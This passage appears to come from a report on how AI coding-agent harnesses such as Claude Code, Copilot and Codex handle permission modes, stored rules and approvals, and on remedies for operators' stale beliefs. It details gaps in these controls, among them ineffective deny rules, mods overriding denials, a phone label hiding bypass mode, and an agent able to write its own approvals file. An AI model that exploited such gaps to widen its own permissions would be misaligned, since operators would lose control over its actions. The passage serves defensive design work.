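| Auto mode tab in `/permissions` | The classifier's rules | The classifier's verdict on a given command |
| `/status` | The settings files that Claude Code loaded | Which file supplied each value |
| Startup warnings | Invalid settings and some suspicious rules | Valid rules the operator has forgotten |

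In a terminal, the status bar shows a pause symbol beside Manual and plan modes and a double arrow beside the other four. "Don't ask" mode, which refuses anything not approved in advance, therefore has the same symbol as bypass mode.

The `/permissions` list is the most useful display for finding a forgotten rule. According to Anthropic, the operator can open it while the agent is working, and deleting a rule takes effect from the next tool call. The newer Auto mode tab arrived in the release of 25 August, eleven days after auto mode became the starting mode on the first plans (Ishikawa, *Claude Code v2.1.246 Major Updates*, 2026).

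However, some rules in the list don't do what they appear to do:

- Claude Code accepts a deny rule such as `Write(docs/**)` but checks file changes only against `Edit` rules, so this one protects nothing.
- An ask rule for all of Bash doesn't cause a prompt for most sandboxed commands if the operator has turned on the sandbox with its usual settings.
- A mod can approve a call that a deny rule refuses, if the machine has no managed settings and the operator isn't using a Team or Enterprise login.

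Some prompts don't come from any listed rule. In Manual mode, `cd app && git status` causes a prompt even though both commands are read-only, because running git in a new folder can run that folder's own scripts. Commands longer than 10,000 characters always cause a prompt. In Anthropic's example prompt, the only explanation is "This command requires approval".

Startup warnings catch a few mistakes. One flags allow rules with a wildcard in a risky place, such as `Bash(git * main)`, which also matches options that make git run another program. Another flags deny and ask rules that name an unknown tool, but it skips names containing an underscore. Tools from connected services always have an underscore in their names, so a misspelt deny rule for one of them produces no warning.

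Claude Code's diagnostic commands are more useful for finding broken files than for explaining permissions. According to Anthropic, `claude --safe-mode` turns off hooks, plugins and other customisations but leaves permissions working as usual, so it can't show whether a stored rule is causing unexpected behaviour. The operator can instead start a session in an empty folder with a fresh configuration. If the behaviour disappears, the cause was in their own or the project's configuration, but they still have to find it. The `/doctor` command proposes fixes and asks before applying them. In September, Anthropic listed making auto mode the user's default as one of the command's proposals, so an operator investigating a missing prompt could accept a change that leads to fewer prompts.

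In Visual Studio Code, operators can review Copilot's approvals with the Manage Tool Approval command and clear them all with Reset Tool Confirmations. But they can't tell from the list alone which commands will run without a prompt. Microsoft warns that Copilot can approve read-only or sandboxed commands before checking the terminal rules, so these commands run without a prompt even if the user has set them to `false`.

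Codex comes closest to answering the operator's question. *Testing Your Codex CLI Configuration* (Vaughan, 2026) describes `codex execpolicy check`, which tests a command against a set of rules without running it. It returns "allow", "prompt" or "forbidden", along with the rules that matched. An operator can test `git push --force origin main` against an organisation's rules and a project's rules together, but has to name the right files, and the check doesn't cover anything else that affects a live session. A separate command, `/debug-config`, lists the settings layers in order and shows where an administrator's limit came from (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Live Configuration*).

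A similar check in Claude Code could give an exact answer in Manual mode if there were no hooks or mods. The harness would have to run a hook to get its result, and running it could have side effects. In auto mode, the check could show that the decision would go to the classifier, but not what the result would be.

### The wrong mode on the phone

Remote Control lets an operator supervise a session running on their own computer from Anthropic's website or phone app. Before Claude Code version 2.1.202, sessions that an operator connected with `/remote-control` or `claude --remote-control` didn't report their permission mode. Anthropic acknowledges that the website and app could therefore show a mode the session wasn't in. The error affected only the label, so Claude Code still generated permission prompts according to the real mode, and they appeared in the app.

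The app now shows the real mode and updates it when the operator changes it at the terminal, except for bypass mode, which the session never reports. Suppose an operator starts a session with bypass mode available, presses Shift+Tab to go from Manual through accept-edits and plan modes to bypass, and then goes out. Their phone still shows Plan, the last mode the session reported. They may take the lack of prompts to mean that the agent is only exploring the code, when it can run almost anything.

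Because prompts followed the real mode, an unexpected prompt reveals the error when the label is too permissive. The operator gets no such warning when the label is too strict, as in the bypass example. A wrong label matters most in bypass mode, and Anthropic doesn't explain why the session leaves that mode out.

Labels can also mean different things in different places. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, the dropdown shows the settings value `default` as "Accept edits", because those sessions approve file edits in every mode. A terminal shows the same value as "Manual".

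### Rules tested in another harness

Better displays would help most if the rules behind them were simple and reliable. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (November 2026), Resham Joshi tries to write such rules down, giving a rule and a test for each of 30 decisions that harness builders have to make. The evidence comes mainly from Crewroom, a desktop harness that Joshi built.

These are the rules that bear most on combining and storing permissions:

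| Rule | Result in Crewroom |
| :-- | :-- |
| Check deny rules and other firm refusals before the mode, hooks, the automatic checker or any prompt | Open; Crewroom breaks it |
| Never let a later step turn a refusal or an ask rule into permission | Tested |
| Let a project file widen permissions only after the person trusts the folder | Tested |
| Run a command without a prompt only if the harness reads it exactly as the shell will | Open; Crewroom breaks it |
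| Save approvals where the model can't write, and show first what they cover | Tested |
| Name the source of every refusal | Tested |

Joshi tested the remedies with a fake model that played back prepared replies. One set of tests combined each kind of rule with each mode and each possible answer from a hook, and checked that the strictest refusal always took precedence. Another put a value that would widen permissions under every settings key the program reads, and checked that nothing changed until the user trusted the folder. A third tried to change the file of saved approvals with every file tool and from a sandboxed shell, in every mode.

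"Tested" means that a test passed when Joshi recorded the evidence, so it rules out only the failures that Joshi looked for. Joshi ran more than a thousand unusual strings through the checker in every mode, and Crewroom still breaks the rule on reading shell commands. The paper gives only the verdict for the rules on refusals and shell commands, so readers can't tell how serious the failures are. Joshi built the harness, wrote the rules and scored the results, and nobody outside the project has repeated the tests.

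The rules are still a useful standard for other products. Claude Code runs hooks before it checks deny rules, which breaks Joshi's rule about order, but this does little harm because a hook's approval can't override a deny rule. Letting a mod approve a call despite a deny rule is more serious, because the rule then no longer blocks the call. In bypass mode, Claude Code also lets the agent write to the file of saved approvals, which Crewroom prevents in every mode.

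Joshi also describes drawbacks of the remedies. Someone who relied on a project's shared allow rules gets a prompt for each command until they trust the folder or write their own rules. Reading commands strictly causes more prompts for unusual but harmless ones. Putting the harness's own reason at the top of each prompt takes an extra row, and stricter handling of risky requests slows approval on a phone. Joshi once saw prompts for harmless commands push a person towards the permissive mode. If that is common, some strict rules could leave operators with less protection.

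### Remedies that inform the operator

One way to correct a stale belief is to tell the operator what the agent may now do.

**Showing the source of each decision.** After running a command, the harness could show what allowed it:

```
git push origin docs     ran without a prompt
allowed by:              Bash(git push *)
from:                    ~/.claude/settings.json
```

The harness must already have much of this information to make the decision. In its telemetry for Cowork, Anthropic records whether each decision came from configuration, a hook, or a permanent or temporary answer by the user. From these categories, an operator could tell that an old approval was responsible, but not which one. Joshi's tests show that a harness can reliably report the source of a refusal, but they didn't involve operators, so they don't show whether anyone would read it.

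This remedy covers all four sources of hidden permissions. It adds clutter, since a long session may include hundreds of commands. It also comes too late for the first push, unless the operator can ask about a command in advance, as in Codex.

**Alerts when settings change.** Claude Code can run a hook called `ConfigChange` when a settings file changes during a session. Anthropic's example logs the time, the kind of settings and the file's path. The hook can also block a change from taking effect, so an operator could use it to stop a colleague's new allow rule from applying mid-task.

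The log in that example doesn't record which rule changed, so the operator would have to compare versions of the file. The hook also misses several kinds of change. According to Anthropic, it doesn't run for policies that arrive from the web console or through device-management software. It doesn't detect a new built-in default, because that doesn't alter any settings file. And it doesn't run if the operator downloads a colleague's changes while Claude Code is closed.

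A comparison at startup would cover more changes. The harness could save the mode and the combined rules at the end of each session, compare them with those at the start of the next, and list only the differences that give the agent more freedom. This would catch a colleague's rule, a new policy or a new starting mode. It wouldn't catch changes to how the classifier judges commands, unless Anthropic also published those changes as rules the harness could compare.

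**Renewed consent after a default changes.** When auto mode became the default, Claude Code showed most operators a one-time notice. It could instead have kept the old mode until the operator chose, so that any change of mode was the operator's direct choice. Claude Code already asked people to choose if their personal file named another mode, so the main change would be to ask everyone.

Crewroom does something similar for hooks. It ties the person's approval to a hash, a short code computed from the hook's configuration, so changing the configuration cancels the approval. Joshi tested this mechanism. The hash doesn't cover the scripts that the hooks run, so someone could change a script after the approval without cancelling it.

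The record of consent can also be wrong. Claude Code, for example, stored consent to an employer's settings when the dialog had never appeared. Even a genuine answer shows only that someone pressed a key. Asking everyone interrupts people who don't care which mode they use, and in an unattended job no one is there to answer.

### Remedies that limit change

The other approach is to keep permissions from growing without the operator's knowledge. This requires less attention from operators but causes more prompts or delays.

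**Session-only approvals.** Copilot in Visual Studio Code offers to remember an approval for the current session or permanently, and Microsoft makes one-time approval the default action. Claude Code's prompt for a shell command offers to remember an approval permanently, but not for just the session. An operator can still allow commands for one session by passing an allow rule with `--settings` at launch, which doesn't change any file, but they have to know in advance which commands they'll need.

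Session-only approvals prevent a forgotten answer from applying months later. They don't affect rules that someone wrote in a settings file, and they lead to more prompts. They probably work best for commands used in unusual jobs. Someone debugging a deployment may need `curl` twenty times in one afternoon and then not again for months.

If saved approvals expired after a fixed period or a period of disuse, an error that allows too much would become one that blocks too much, which is much easier to notice. Joshi's options for storing approvals include a personal file, a project file and session memory, but not an expiry date.

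The limit should apply only to allow rules, since an expired deny rule would give the agent more freedom. It would suit interactive sessions better than scheduled jobs. A job that runs once a quarter could lose its approval after 60 days of disuse and fail every time, because nobody is there to renew it.

**Restoring a reviewed rule file.** An operator can keep a clean copy of the local settings file and restore it regularly. The command-line tool ctx has commands for this, described in its *Permission Snapshots*. One command saves a reviewed copy, which the team commits to version control. Another replaces the local file with that copy, which removes any approvals saved since the copy was made.

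Restoring the file is a sound idea, but the suggested way of automating it is weak. ctx's suggestion is to put an instruction in CLAUDE.md asking the agent to restore the file at the start of each session. Nothing enforces that instruction, and it relies on the model to reset its own permissions. A script that restores the file before launching Claude Code would be more dependable. Restoring also overwrites the whole file, so it removes any deny rule the operator has added since the last review.

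Sharing the copy creates another risk. If a colleague added a broad allow rule to it, each restore would put the rule in the operator's local file, where it normally takes effect without the workspace trust step. The reviewed copy therefore needs at least as much scrutiny as the project's own settings. ctx includes instructions but no test results.

**Holding back updates.** Operators can turn off Claude Code's automatic updates or choose its stable channel, whose releases Anthropic described in July as usually about a week old. With a week's delay, version 2.1.228, the first that could start in auto mode by default, would have reached the stable channel around 18 August, four days after the new default began. The delay gives operators time to read about a change, but only if they look for it.

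Administrators can set a maximum version, but if they mistype it, Claude Code ignores the limit. Holding back updates also doesn't stop changes that Anthropic makes on its servers, such as choosing a different classifier model, and it means the operator misses fixes. For example, anyone who stayed on a version before 2.1.251 kept the bug that left running sessions in auto mode after an administrator had disabled it.

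The table shows which of the four sources each remedy could address.

| Remedy | Settings files | Remembered approvals | Managed policies | Built-in defaults |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Showing the source of each decision | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alerts from Claude Code's hook | During a session | Unclear | Local policy files only | No |
| Comparison at startup | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the starting mode |
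| Renewed consent | If tied to the file's contents | No | Only if the employer allows a refusal | Yes |
| Session-only approvals | No | Yes | No | No |
| Expiry dates | Personal allow rules | Yes | No | No |
| Restoring a reviewed file | Local file only | Yes | No | No |
| Holding back updates | No | No | No | Partly |

"Unclear" appears because Anthropic says the hook responds to changes made by another program or an editor, whereas Claude Code itself saves the operator's answers. An operator could check whether the hook responds to those saves by choosing "don't ask again" with the logging hook in place.

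### Whether people would read more notices

Operators might dismiss notices as readily as they approve prompts, in which case showing sources, sending alerts and asking for renewed consent would add interruptions without correcting anyone's beliefs. Session-only approvals and expiry dates are less vulnerable to this problem because they remove permission, but they also lead to a new prompt, which a careless operator can approve.

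One reply is that a notice shown only after a change would be much rarer than a prompt. Between July and November 2026, a Pro subscriber would have received about four notices for the changes described earlier: two about pushes, one about the new starting mode and one about mods. Someone who answers dozens of prompts a day might well give more attention to a message that appears once a month.

However, making notices rare isn't enough to ensure that operators pay attention to them. Anthropic's testers paid less attention to prompts as they answered more of them, but most approved the dangerous command even early in a session. A notice may also appear just as the operator is trying to start work. Settings files could also change often in a busy project, so the harness would need to skip notices for changes that only restrict the agent.

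Notices also have to be accurate and appear only once. In one of Joshi's tests, the harness checks the same lasting problem five times and must show exactly one notice. Crewroom passes its tests against duplicates, but in other runs it reported that a command had timed out when the command had finished. People who see a few false notices like that have good reason to ignore later ones.

When operators are told about a permission change may matter more than how often they are told. Suppose a colleague deletes the project's ask rule for pushes. A notice at startup would report the deletion, but the operator might not see why it matters. If the harness instead waited until the agent next tried to push, it could ask once: "This used to need your approval. Allow it from now on?" The operator would be judging a real command, and the push would wait for an answer. This would add one prompt for each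 change that affects the operator's work and none for other changes. An unattended job would still stop at that prompt, so its owner would need to review the changes beforehand.
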